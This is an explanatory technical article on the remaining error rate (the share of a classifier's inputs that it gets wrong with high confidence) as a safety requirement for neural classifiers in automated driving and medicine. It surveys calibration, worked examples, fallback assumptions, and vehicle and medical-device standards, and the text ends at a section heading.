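# Remaining Error at High Confidence as a Safety Requirement for Neural Classifiers in Automated Driving and Medicine

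## Why confident mistakes matter more than average accuracy

The remaining error rate (RER) of a classifier is the share of all its inputs that it classifies wrongly with high confidence. It is used as a safety measure for neural networks in automated driving and medicine, where a system can often take precautions when it is uncertain. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from each field: a car whose detection network cannot confidently establish whether an obstruction lies ahead should rely more on its other sensors for braking, and a diagnosis network with low confidence should pass control to a doctor. A low confidence score triggers both precautions, so the system acts on a wrong answer if the score is high. Average accuracy counts that mistake the same as one that a doctor or a second sensor would have caught.

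### How a network arrives at a confidence score

A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. For a car's camera the list might be static object, pedestrian and vehicle; for a skin clinic, benign and malignant. A neural classifier does this through layers of arithmetic whose weights a training procedure has adjusted on labelled examples. The last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, which can be of any size and either sign. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

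$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j)}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and $K$ is the number of classes. The class with the largest $p_k$ is the prediction. That largest value, the maximum softmax score, is the usual confidence score.

If a classifier produces logits of 4, 2 and 0 for static object, pedestrian and vehicle, the softmax values are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and it predicts "static object" with a score of 0.867. Raising the first logit from 4 to 6 increases that score to 0.980. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attributed many high scores to the fast growth of the exponential, which means a small addition to a logit can change the output a great deal. The values must also add up to one over the listed classes, even when the input belongs to none of them. When Hendrycks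 and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the mean score was 91%.

To use the score, an engineer sets a threshold. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) describes how deployed vision models accept a prediction if its score is at or above the threshold and abstain otherwise. Accepted predictions are called *certain* and the rest *uncertain*, based only on their scores. With a threshold of 0.95, the prediction for the static object is uncertain at a score of 0.867 and certain at 0.980.

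A confidence threshold helps only if wrong predictions tend to score lower than correct ones, and Hendrycks and Gimpel found that they do. When they compared a randomly chosen correct prediction with a randomly chosen wrong one, the correct one had the higher score 97% of the time for handwritten digits, 93% for photographs in 10 classes and 87% for photographs in 100 classes. But the wrong predictions still had mean scores of 86%, 80% and 66% on those three datasets, so some of them exceed any practical threshold.

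Calibration is the separate question of whether a score of 0.95 means a 95% chance of being right. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated, 80 of every 100 predictions scored 0.8 are correct. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer network had an average score well above its accuracy, while the average score of a small five-layer network of 1990s design closely matched its accuracy. Their explanation was that once a large network gets nearly all its training examples right, training can reduce the loss further only by raising the scores. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three recent image models were instead *under*confident on inputs like those they had trained on. Scores still generally rose relative to accuracy when the images differed from the training data. The architectures also ranked differently on four medical image datasets than on web photographs.

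A confidence score of 0.95 does not mean the same thing in every model. Even with perfect calibration, one in twenty of the predictions scored exactly 0.95 would be wrong, so confident errors still have to be counted.

### Four outcomes and two rates

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning with Safety-Related Metrics* (2020), Henne, Schwaiger, Roscher and Weiss of the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Germany proposed counting predictions by whether they are correct and whether they are certain.

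| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The system acts on a right prediction (CC) | The fallback runs without need (UC) |
| Incorrect | The system acts on a wrong prediction (CI) | The fallback runs and can prevent harm (UI) |

The outcome that matters most for safety is CI, the confident error. Henne and colleagues illustrate it with a network that mistakes a pedestrian for a static object. If the confidence score is high, the car plans its path as if the pedestrian will not move, which can lead to a collision. If the score is low, the same mistake can trigger the system's fallback for uncertain predictions, such as slowing down, and the car avoids the collision. Four years earlier, Hendrycks and Gimpel had described the medical counterpart, in which a diagnosis model classifies a difficult case with high confidence instead of flagging it for a human, so the wrong diagnosis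 goes through.

From the table come two rates. With $N$ for the number of all inputs and $n$ for the count in a cell,

$$\text{RER} = \frac{n_{CI}}{N}, \qquad \text{RAR} = \frac{n_{CC}}{N}.$$

RAR, the remaining accuracy rate, is the share of inputs on which the system acts on a correct prediction. RER and RAR are both fractions of all inputs, including those sent to the fallback. Dividing the confident errors by only the certain predictions gives selective risk instead. RER and RAR add up to the coverage, the share of inputs on which the prediction is certain.

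The ordinary error rate is RER plus the share of uncertain errors, $n_{UI}/N$, so RER can never exceed it. A developer can lower RER by reducing the number of errors or by getting more of them to score below the threshold, but accuracy measures only the first improvement.

Suppose that two classifiers each process 10,000 inputs and each make 300 errors.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
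| Certain and correct | 9,000 | 9,500 |
| Certain and incorrect | 30 | 210 |
| Uncertain and correct | 700 | 200 |
| Uncertain and incorrect | 270 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 97% | 97% |
| RER | 0.3% | 2.1% |
| RAR | 90% | 95% |

A and B have the same accuracy, but B makes seven times as many confident errors. B also causes fewer interruptions, since it sends only 290 inputs to the fallback. A sends 970, including 700 that it had classified correctly. Choosing B over A therefore means 680 fewer fallback cases but 180 more confident errors. That is a terrible trade-off in a car that must recognise pedestrians, though it might be reasonable for sorting holiday photographs.

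The figures hold for only one threshold per classifier, so they do not prove that A is the better network. Raising B's threshold would make some of its certain predictions uncertain, which could lower RER and RAR but not raise either. B might then match A, or it might lose far more correct predictions than A did in reaching an RER of 0.3%, and only results at other thresholds can show which.

RER does not reflect how severe different mistakes are, even though Henne and colleagues object to accuracy partly for that same shortcoming. The pedestrian example can obscure this limitation. If the scores are high, mistaking a pedestrian for a lamp post and mistaking a lamp post for a tree each add one to $n_{CI}$. RER separates the errors that a fallback can catch from those that it cannot, so a limit that should also reflect severity needs a separate count of the dangerous confusions.

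Names for these measures vary in the literature, and "silent failure rate" has two different definitions. *When Shallow Wins* (2026), a paper on reasoning in language models, uses the same four outcomes and defines it as the share of confident errors among all inputs. This is RER, though with a different kind of score. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), on classifiers of toxic text, instead divides confident errors by all *errors*. By that definition, classifier A has a silent failure rate of 10% and classifier B one of 70%. A much better classifier with only three errors in 10,000 inputs, two of them confident, would have a rate of 67%, almost as bad as B's, although its RER is 0.02%. Readers therefore need to check the denominator before interpreting a published rate of this kind.

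### The fallback that the requirement takes for granted

A limit on RER rests on the assumption that uncertain errors are harmless, which is true only if the system has a safe fallback and uses it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) state this assumption explicitly in their safety argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl. They assume that the system has a safe backup strategy for low confidence, such as slowing the vehicle to a stop, and that unsafe situations therefore arise only from confident but wrong predictions.

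Henne and colleagues place the classifier inside a safety envelope. A monitor continuously watches the network and, if it detects a fault, isolates the network and switches to a verified safety path. This avoids the need to verify the network itself, which Henne and colleagues considered intractable for large perception networks at the time. But when the monitor relies on the confidence score, the safety envelope is only as reliable as that score, which comes from the same network it is meant to check.

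The comparison between the two classifiers depends on the assumption that the fallback always prevents harm. If it prevents harm in only nine out of ten cases in which an uncertain prediction was wrong, 27 of classifier A's 270 uncertain errors become harmful. Added to its 30 confident errors, they nearly double its total to 57. Classifier B's total rises from 210 to 219, so the sevenfold difference shrinks to less than fourfold. If there is no fallback and the system acts on every prediction, both classifiers have 300 harmful errors, and accuracy is the right measure. The argument for RER therefore applies to the whole system, and a low RER is weak evidence of safety unless the developer also shows that the fallback works.

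A low RER is also very easy to achieve by setting the threshold so high that no prediction reaches it. This removes all confident errors, but it removes the confident correct predictions too, so a car would just stand still. Henne and colleagues point out that such a system would stay in fallback mode permanently and never do its job.

Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose that a requirement state both a maximum RER and a minimum RAR. For example, a specification might set a maximum RER of 0.5% and a minimum RAR of 85%. Classifier A meets both limits, Classifier B fails on RER, and the classifier that is never certain fails on RAR. Limits of this kind may be achievable. Bloomfield and colleagues note that some methods in the 2020 benchmark kept RER below 0.1% with RAR above 80% on German traffic signs, but add that the dataset was limited and the figures would still need to improve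 significantly.

They advise against writing a confidence threshold into the requirement. Different methods score confidence on different scales, and in their reading of the benchmark, a threshold of 0.7 for one method had about the same effect as 0.9 for another. The specification should instead fix two rates, how often the system acts wrongly and how often it acts at all, and the developer should then find a suitable threshold each time the model is trained. A clause such as "the system shall act only on predictions scored 0.99 or higher" limits neither rate, even though it sounds strict.

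### Three meanings of "confidence"

Safety documents use the word "confidence" for three different things, often on the same page, so a reader can mistake a high value of one for evidence of another.

The confidence score belongs to a single prediction. The network computes it anew for every image, and it concerns that image only.

A statistical confidence level describes a test procedure. Classifier A made 30 confident errors on 10,000 inputs, but another 10,000 would have given a slightly different count. If the test inputs were independent draws from the conditions of use, the result supports the claim, at a 95% confidence level, that A's true RER is below about 0.41%. A bound computed this way falls below the true rate in at most 5% of repeated tests. This 95% is unrelated to a classifier confidence threshold of 0.95. *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2020)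 distinguishes the two by using a separate symbol, $\delta$, for the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. In its planning experiments, stricter values of $\delta$, from $10^{-1}$ down to $10^{-4}$, produced more conservative results.

Setting a threshold on a score does not by itself guarantee an error level. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026), which studies detectors for anomalous machine sounds and manipulated images, stresses that the plain accept-or-abstain rule has no formal guarantee, so its failures contradict no theorem. The harm comes from people who read its declared error budget as a guarantee.

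The last meaning of confidence is trust in a safety argument. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) defines assurance as grounds for "justified confidence" that a claim holds or will hold. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) reports that qualitative methods of assessing this confidence typically rely on expert judgement and a search for "defeaters", specific reasons to doubt a claim or its evidence. Quantitative methods produce a number. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses the probability that the argument adequately supports its main claim.

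All three can apply to one car. Its network scores a prediction at 0.97, a test bounds its RER below 0.41% at the 95% level, and an assessor gives the safety case a probability of 0.8. The assessor may accept the statistics and still doubt the safety case. Bloomfield and colleagues list insufficient test coverage, hazards that the case leaves out and personal bias among the possible sources of doubt, and a larger sample of the same test images would remove none of them. If the 10,000 images all came from dry roads in daylight, the 0.41% bound does not apply to the same car in rain at night.

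## What vehicle standards and medical device rules ask for

The standards and laws that apply to classifiers in cars and clinics require a risk analysis, evidence and often a safety case, and a few of them cover confidence scores. They don't set a maximum remaining error rate (RER), so a developer who wants to specify "RER at most 0.5%" has to choose that figure and justify it.

A law such as the EU's AI Act applies to everyone in its scope. Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are voluntary, and the word "shall" in them binds only companies that claim to conform. ISO also issues technical specifications and publicly available specifications (PAS), which need less consensus than a full standard, and technical reports, which contain no requirements. Voluntary standards can still matter in law, because product laws typically require development in line with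 the state of the art (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025, *What's Really Different with AI?*), and standards help define the state of the art.

### Malfunctions and insufficient performance

ISO 26262, last revised in 2018, covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems malfunction. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3, where C3 means that a driver could hardly prevent harm). The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, or only the label QM, for ordinary quality management, if the combination is among the least risky. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table, which for ratings of 1 or more amounts to adding the three numbers: 10 gives ASIL D,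 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. If a car with nobody watching the road fails to brake for pedestrians in a city, the event might rate S3, E4 and C3, which would make it ASIL D.

ISO 26262 is a poor fit for confident errors, because a network can mistake a pedestrian for a static object while all the hardware and code work as designed. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* that the standard starts from a safe functional specification and deals only with deviations from it. If the specification doesn't say that the car should slow for potholes, driving into one at full speed is not a malfunction. The paper describes the safety work behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which lets the driver look away from the road in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

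Werling and colleagues also object that ISO 26262 expects engineers to resolve every error they identify. Their example is a requirement to detect any pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre. No current perception system can do this with certainty, so enough testing will always find a violation, and fixing it will not prevent others.

ISO 26262 uses probabilities for random hardware failures, and its target for ASIL D is fewer than $10^{-8}$ dangerous failures per hour. This target was never meant for classification errors, and using it as a limit on RER would be a mistake. A camera classifier that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 inputs an hour, so if every confident error counted as a dangerous failure, the permitted RER would be about $3 \times 10^{-13}$. No realistic test could confirm such a low rate.

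ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which ISO 26262 leaves out. It addresses hazards from insufficient performance or foreseeable misuse in a system without faults. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard's model of how such a hazard arises. A triggering condition exposes a functional insufficiency in a component, which then produces a wrong output that may lead to hazardous vehicle behaviour. For example, low sun might expose an insufficiency in a network that had seen too few backlit pedestrians in training.

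The developer has to set a criterion for acceptable residual risk and show that the vehicle meets it. Abrecht and colleagues cite clause 11, under which the developer must validate that the risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and clause 13, which makes monitoring in the field mandatory. Abbaspour and colleagues list four principles on which a developer can base the criterion:

- the new system is at least as good overall as the one it replaces;
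- its safety benefits outweigh any risks it adds;
- risk is as low as reasonably practicable;
- the technology adds little to the natural death rate.

The developer then breaks the criterion down into validation targets for classes of driving scenario. None of the four principles yields an error rate for a classifier by itself.

The European Commission's 2022 regulation on type approval of fully automated vehicles, which binds manufacturers seeking that approval, gives $10^{-7}$ fatalities per hour of operation as an indicative criterion. Because this criterion measures deaths at the level of the whole vehicle, drawing any conclusion from it about a classifier's RER requires many assumptions about traffic, braking and other sensors.

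A hazard caused by a confident error can be rated too low to receive an ASIL. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm analysed a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The car offers the feature only when its perception software is highly confident that the road qualifies. In their scenario, the software places the car on the motorway when it is on a similar road alongside, and the driver accepts the offer. They rate the event S2, E2 and C2, a total of 6, which makes it QM. ISO 21448 still requires an assessment of the residual risk, because severity and controllability are both above zero. A team that applied only ISO 26262 might never examine how often the software is confidently wrong about the road.

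### Engineers' lists of safety concerns

Engineers at Bosch listed "unreliable confidence information" as a safety concern almost five years before ISO published its first vehicle specification for AI. It is the fifth of nine concerns about neural networks in driving in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020). Several of the others are about data, such as training images that represent the real world poorly or test images that resemble the training images too closely.

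Willers and colleagues reasoned that safety engineers already know how to design a fallback, such as an emergency manoeuvre or a handover to the driver, but need a reliable signal for when to start it. Besides the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues had found, they warned that networks built with a common type of activation function can produce arbitrarily high class probabilities for inputs far from the training data. They called confidence information a "vital enabler" of a safety argument, even though it does not improve the predictions.

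The ninth concern Willers and colleagues raise is that common metrics measure average performance and ignore the consequences of an error. If a car travelling at 30 km/h fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away, it is in no danger of hitting them, but the error counts as much as failing to detect someone directly in front of the car. Willers and colleagues complained that this makes a network look less safe than it is. It can also make a network look safer than it is, if the network detects distant pedestrians well and near ones badly. RER addresses the fifth concern but not the ninth.

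Abrecht and colleagues later expanded the nine concerns to fourteen and grouped them by whether they arise from the open world, the data, the network itself, or its evaluation. They renamed the fifth concern "uncertainty quantification challenges". They report that the idea of safety concerns inspired ISO/PAS 8800, but they are not neutral on this point, since two of them had worked on the list that introduced the idea.

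Their later list covers networks that make many predictions per image, such as object detectors, but not classifiers that give one label to a whole image. If a detector misses a pedestrian, it makes no prediction for that pedestrian, so there is no confidence score to compare with the threshold. The car still drives on as it would after a confident error. A specification that applies RER to a detector must therefore state what counts as one input and whether missed objects count as confident errors.

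Turning a safety concern into a requirement takes a way to decide whether the evidence is good enough. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) break each concern down into "verifiable requirements" that are either met or not met, often by comparing a metric with a threshold. They tried the method on a driverless regional train. They also warn that the effect of a component's metric on the safety of the whole system may be unclear, so setting a fixed threshold for every metric can create false confidence. They therefore propose that safety engineers, AI specialists and experts in the application judge the evidence together and record why it is adequate. This is sensible, but it makes the outcome depend on which experts take part.

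What a requirement limits depends on its wording. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples of what a practitioner might ask for. A hospital might want software that analyses a CT scan only if it is 99.5% certain. A factory might want to automate as much inspection as possible, provided that fewer than 1 in 10,000 products leave the plant with a defect. If the hospital's developer reads "99.5% certain" as a softmax score, the requirement does not cap the number of errors, for the same reasons that Bloomfield and colleagues advise against writing thresholds into specifications. The factory's requirement does cap errors and is close to an RER limit combined with a demand for high coverage, although it also counts defects that the human inspectors miss.

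### ISO/PAS 8800 and its clauses on uncertainty

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, its voluntary specification for AI in road vehicles, in December 2024 and already lists it as due for revision. The specification tailors and extends ISO 26262 for AI malfunctions and ISO 21448 for AI that performs inadequately even though it has no fault. It applies to AI in series-production road vehicles except mopeds and focuses on machine learning, but does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail.

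ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) sets no universal limits. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses in vehicles, with different safety requirements, and the technology is changing too fast for the document to give detailed requirements for an acceptably low residual risk. It instead offers principles for building a "project-specific assurance argument". This is reasonable, because an RER of 0.3% would be alarming for a network that recognises pedestrians but might be harmless for one that recognises parking signs.

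The contents list nevertheless shows that the drafters considered the matters on which an RER limit depends. Clause 9.5.2 covers deriving refined safety requirements "to manage uncertainty", clause 9.5.4 covers restricting how often insufficient outputs occur, and clause 9.5.5 covers metrics, measurements and the design of thresholds. Clause 9.5.5 is brief, since it starts on page 54 and the next clause starts on page 55. Clause 8.6 covers the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments. An annex describes typical performance metrics for machine learning. In the August 2024 draft, Annex G has a heading on "confidence calibration and uncertainty quantification", but that annex is informative, so a company can conform without following it.

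The requirements are mostly about process. Hawkins (2025) restates many of them in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide for the British standards body BSI. A developer must trace each AI safety requirement to a safety requirement on the AI system, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of failure, and must justify why the refined requirements are sufficient. The developer must also tell the team responsible for the surrounding system if the AI does not fully meet its requirements, or meets them for only some inputs. For example, if a classifier's RER were below the limit by day but above it at night, the developer would have to tell that team, which could then restrict the feature to daylight. None of the requirements Hawkins restates contains an error rate or requires a confidence score.

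According to Abbaspour and colleagues, a developer also has to approve any modified AI system again before releasing it. Retraining changes the network's weights, and Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that fine-tuning makes all earlier proofs and validations of a model obsolete. An RER measured before retraining is therefore no evidence for the retrained network.

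ISO's introduction extends the guidance to AI used "as a safety mechanism", as well as to AI that performs the driving function. If a vehicle's fallback depends on a neural network's confidence score to prevent harm, the developer has to examine the score as a safety mechanism in its own right. Showing that the network's predictions are accurate would not be enough.

Abbaspour and colleagues give an example of how a developer might derive requirements for software that checks whether a car is inside its operational design domain. The software computes a confidence score at least five times a second, and if the score falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and start to slow down within 100 milliseconds. They chose the 0.80 threshold as an illustration, and it does not come from the standard. The requirement would still be met if the software wrongly classified the car as inside its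 domain with a score of 0.90.

Another requirement in the example does limit errors by requiring the software to be correct at least 99% of the time and to make no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five outputs a second, the software produces 180,000 outputs in ten hours, so the first limit would allow 1,800 wrong outputs while the second allows one false classification. The stricter limit makes sense only if a long episode of wrong outputs counts as a single false classification, which the requirement does not specify. Neither limit distinguishes errors made at high confidence from other errors.

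For validation, Abbaspour and colleagues propose measuring the risk in tests and comparing it with a target, such as one undesired event per million kilometres. If the risk is too high, the developer would raise the confidence threshold, in their example from 0.80 to 0.85, to meet the target.

Other published applications suggest that the specification's reach varies. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) combines ISO/PAS 8800 with ISO 26262 alone for a network that estimates the charge left in a battery, because the system has no complex sensors. Safety requirements pass from the surrounding system down to the AI system, and problems found in the AI go back up. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor that checks a network's behaviour against formal rules during operation and keeps an audit log, and presents this as a concrete route to certification under both documents.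 Such a log can prove which rule the monitor checked and when, but not how often the network is confidently wrong in ways that no rule covers.

### The missing step from vehicle risk to error rate

The most serious objection to ISO/PAS 8800 comes from Werling and colleagues, who argue that it assumes the developer has already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to break the vehicle's acceptable risk down into error rates and assign them to the AI component. But ISO 26262 has no method for perception errors. ISO 21448 suggests a breakdown for Level 3 and above but is vague about how to do it, and it only mentions essential statistical methods such as simulating many random driving situations.

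This gap causes little trouble in cars where the driver is still in charge, as Werling and colleagues show with the example of a lane-keeping system. The driver could not control a violent steering movement, so engineers limit the steering force with a simple mechanism that needs no neural network. The driver can correct the remaining errors, and an acceptable rate might be one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours, which a manufacturer can demonstrate on the road. At Level 3 the driver may be reading, so the perception system has to be far more reliable, and demonstrating that reliability by testing the whole vehicle would take a large fleet many years.

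Nolte and colleagues, who include engineers from Mercedes-Benz and MAN, make much the same criticism. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that system-level requirements already exist and obliges developers to trace them to AI requirements, but it gives no specific method for doing so. They add that researchers are still working out which system-level safety metrics are effective. The difficulty was known while the specification was in preparation. Fraunhofer IKS's 2023 slides, *Uncertainty in ML safety assurance*, list how to derive threshold values for metrics as one of the questions to answer in a safety argument.

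ISO could reply that it deliberately left hazard and risk analysis out of ISO/PAS 8800 because the vehicle-level standards cover it. That is a fair division of labour, but it does not help developers if the document ISO refers them to leaves the method open. BMW has an interest in the objection, since Werling and colleagues present their own framework as the solution. The objection is more credible because Nolte and colleagues agree with it, and because the BSI guide's stop-sign example arrives at a per-frame detection requirement of 95% without stating how many missed signs it started from.

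Beyond the breakdown of targets, Burton and Herd (2023) report significant debate over whether a convincing safety argument is possible at all for functions as complex as camera-based obstacle detection. A survey by Ullrich and colleagues, published a month before ISO/PAS 8800, concluded that current assurance methods could not address AI's inherent challenges and that vehicle standards lagged behind general AI standards in their attention to data and the whole lifecycle. ISO/PAS 8800 has clauses on datasets and on re-evaluating the safety argument during operation, which partly answer the lifecycle criticism but do not supply the missing error rates.

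### Other standards that a vehicle developer may meet

ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, is a technical specification for the safety of automated driving systems. Its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800, the AI specification, to these systems, so a developer of a Level 3 car would use the two together. The developer would still set its own risk targets.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case and lists many topics the case must address, but it sets no minimum performance level. Developers must define safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. RER could be one of these indicators. If a safety case claimed an RER below 0.1% and field data showed 0.4%, the developer would have to revisit the claim. However, RER is difficult to measure on the road because most inputs have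 no verified label.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, from 2024, discusses AI in safety functions across all industries. As a technical report, it contains no requirements. It sorts AI technologies into classes by how well existing safety standards can handle them, and ISO explains in its introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 that ISO 26262 is sufficient for Class I. Existing standards are harder to apply to deep networks for perception. ISO and IEC have been developing the report into a technical specification, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples.

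The German DIN SPEC 92005, also from 2024, gives terminology, guidelines and requirements for quantifying uncertainty in machine learning. It is useful for a developer who has to explain how a confidence score is produced. It is voluntary and is not specific to vehicles or medicine. It sets no limit on confident errors, so a developer could follow good practice in estimating a network's uncertainty and the network could still have an RER that is too high for its purpose.

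### Medical devices

Medical device rules approach the same problem through risk to the patient. ISO 14971, last revised in 2019, requires a manufacturer to identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them, and keep collecting information after the device goes on sale. The manufacturer must also set the criteria for acceptable risk, which the standard does not specify. ISO 14971 is voluntary, but EU law requires risk management for medical devices, and both European and American regulators recognise the standard as a way to carry it out.

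The standard defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Its guidance splits this probability into the chance that a hazardous situation arises and the chance that the situation then leads to harm. For example, a hazardous situation arises when a skin classifier confidently labels a melanoma as benign and the clinic sends the patient home. Harm follows if nobody discovers the cancer in time. RER contributes only to the first probability, and it also counts the opposite mistake, a harmless mole confidently labelled malignant, which has very different consequences.

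BS/AAMI 34971, issued in 2023 by the British and American standards bodies for the field, is a guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. It describes hazards from poor data, bias, systems that change after release, and overtrust, where users depend on the software more than they should. Overtrust can undermine a fallback that relies on a doctor. If the screen displays a diagnosis with a score of 94%, a doctor who is supposed to review it independently may simply agree. The guide adds no binding duties and sets no permitted error rate. ISO plans to cover machine learning in TS 24971-2, the second part of its own guidance on ISO 14971.

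The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published the draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* in January 2025. It describes what a manufacturer should submit about a device's design, data, performance and monitoring, and recommends performance estimates with confidence intervals, overall and for relevant groups of patients. It sets no general limit on any kind of error. The draft is not for implementation, and FDA guidance is non-binding even when final.

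The FDA's much older *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, from 2007, comes closer to the idea behind RER. In it, the FDA warns manufacturers against discarding indeterminate results when they calculate a test's performance. An uncertain prediction that goes to a doctor is in effect an indeterminate result, so the warning applies to classifiers as well.

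Classifier A from the earlier example made 9,030 certain predictions, 9,000 of them correct. If its manufacturer left out the 970 uncertain ones, it could advertise an accuracy of 99.7%. A doctor might then expect the software to settle nearly every case correctly, when it does so for 90%. A classifier that was certain about only 100 of the 10,000 inputs, and right about all 100, could advertise 100%. RER and RAR avoid this distortion because both are fractions of all inputs. A manufacturer who reports them alongside coverage also shows how many cases are left for the doctor.

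### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the only one of these documents that will impose binding accuracy duties on high-risk AI as a category. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's lifecycle. Providers must declare accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The article lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve robustness, but it does not mention confidence scores or set any numerical threshold.

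A provider could meet the duty to declare accuracy with a figure that doesn't show how many errors were made at high confidence. For example, the declared accuracy would be 97% for both classifiers A and B. The wording also allows better metrics, so a provider could declare RER and RAR with the threshold at which it measured them. The technical standards that support the Act will largely determine whether regulators expect this.

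Article 15 does not yet apply to these systems. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (*The National Law Review*, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices that need an independent assessment. Article 15 does not directly bind makers of type-approved road vehicles, but the Commission must take its requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

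### Comparison of the documents

| Document | Does it bind? | Confidence scores | Closest thing to a limit on confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262:2018 | Voluntary | Not addressed | Target rates for random hardware failures |
| ISO 21448:2022 | Voluntary | Not prescribed | The developer's own risk criterion and validation targets |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Voluntary, due for revision | Calibration appears in an informative annex of the draft | Clauses on uncertainty, insufficient outputs and thresholds |
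| ISO/TS 5083:2025 | Voluntary | Through its application of ISO/PAS 8800 | The developer's own risk targets |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Not prescribed | Safety performance indicators that the developer defines |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 | Information only; TS 22440 is to add requirements | Not prescribed | Classes of AI technology |
| DIN SPEC 92005 | Voluntary | Central subject | Requirements for uncertainty methods |
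| ISO 14971:2019 | Voluntary, recognised by regulators | Not addressed | The manufacturer's criteria for acceptable risk |
| BS/AAMI 34971:2023 | Guidance | Not prescribed | Advice on machine-learning hazards, including overtrust |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled software | Draft of January 2025; non-binding even when final | Not prescribed | Performance estimates with confidence intervals |
| FDA guidance on diagnostic tests, 2007 | Non-binding | Not addressed | Advice against discarding indeterminate results |
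| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law; applies to AI in medical devices from August 2028 | Not addressed | Duty to declare accuracy and its metrics |

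## Deriving the permitted rate from the harm

A developer can work out a maximum remaining error rate (RER) backwards from the harm that confident errors could cause. The steps are to name the harmful event, decide how often it may happen, estimate how often a confident error leads to it, and divide. If $T$ is the tolerable number of harmful events per hour, $n$ the number of inputs per hour and $h$ the probability that a confident error ends in harm, then

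$$\text{RER}_{\max} = \frac{T}{n \cdot h}.$$

Werling and colleagues do this for a car that drives itself in traffic jams. The vehicle ahead steers around another that has stopped between two lanes, and the car has to avoid hitting the stopped vehicle. The harmful event is a fatal collision, which they tolerate at a rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour. The situation arises once in 50 hours, so $n$ is 0.02. A car that doesn't react always crashes, and one crash in ten is fatal, so $h$ is 0.1. The result is $5 \times 10^{-7}$, or one failure in two million encounters. This limit covers every reason why the car might not react, so a classifier would be allowed only part of it.

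The figures are illustrative, but they show where each estimate comes from. In the same example, human drivers cause 10 deaths per billion hours, so the tolerated rate for this one situation is a tenth of the human rate for all situations. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) suggests taking such criteria from an existing system, standards or stakeholders' views. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes human performance as a common benchmark, but the targets for self-driving cars range from as safe as a human driver to 100 times safer. The choice of target alone can therefore change the permitted RER by a factor of 100.

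The estimate of $h$ is usually the weakest. Werling and colleagues take the chance of a collision from simulations and the chance of injury from accident statistics and crash simulations, then multiply them. They warn that this can understate the risk when the factors share a cause. For example, trucks can be harder to track because of their length, and a collision with a truck can also be more severe. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which derives a limit on missed objects from human accident rates, assumes that misses are equally likely at every speed but says this may not hold. If a network misses more objects at high speed, where crashes do more damage, the derived limit is too high.

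A limit of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ is also too low to test directly, since it would take about two million encounters without a failure. Werling and colleagues therefore use three sensor channels (camera, radar and lidar), and the car brakes when at least two of them signal for braking. If the channels failed independently, each could miss about one vehicle in 2,450 and the system would still meet the limit. But the vehicle in this example is stationary, and radar and lidar both sometimes have trouble distinguishing stationary objects from the background, so their failures may not be independent.

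### The BSI stop-sign example
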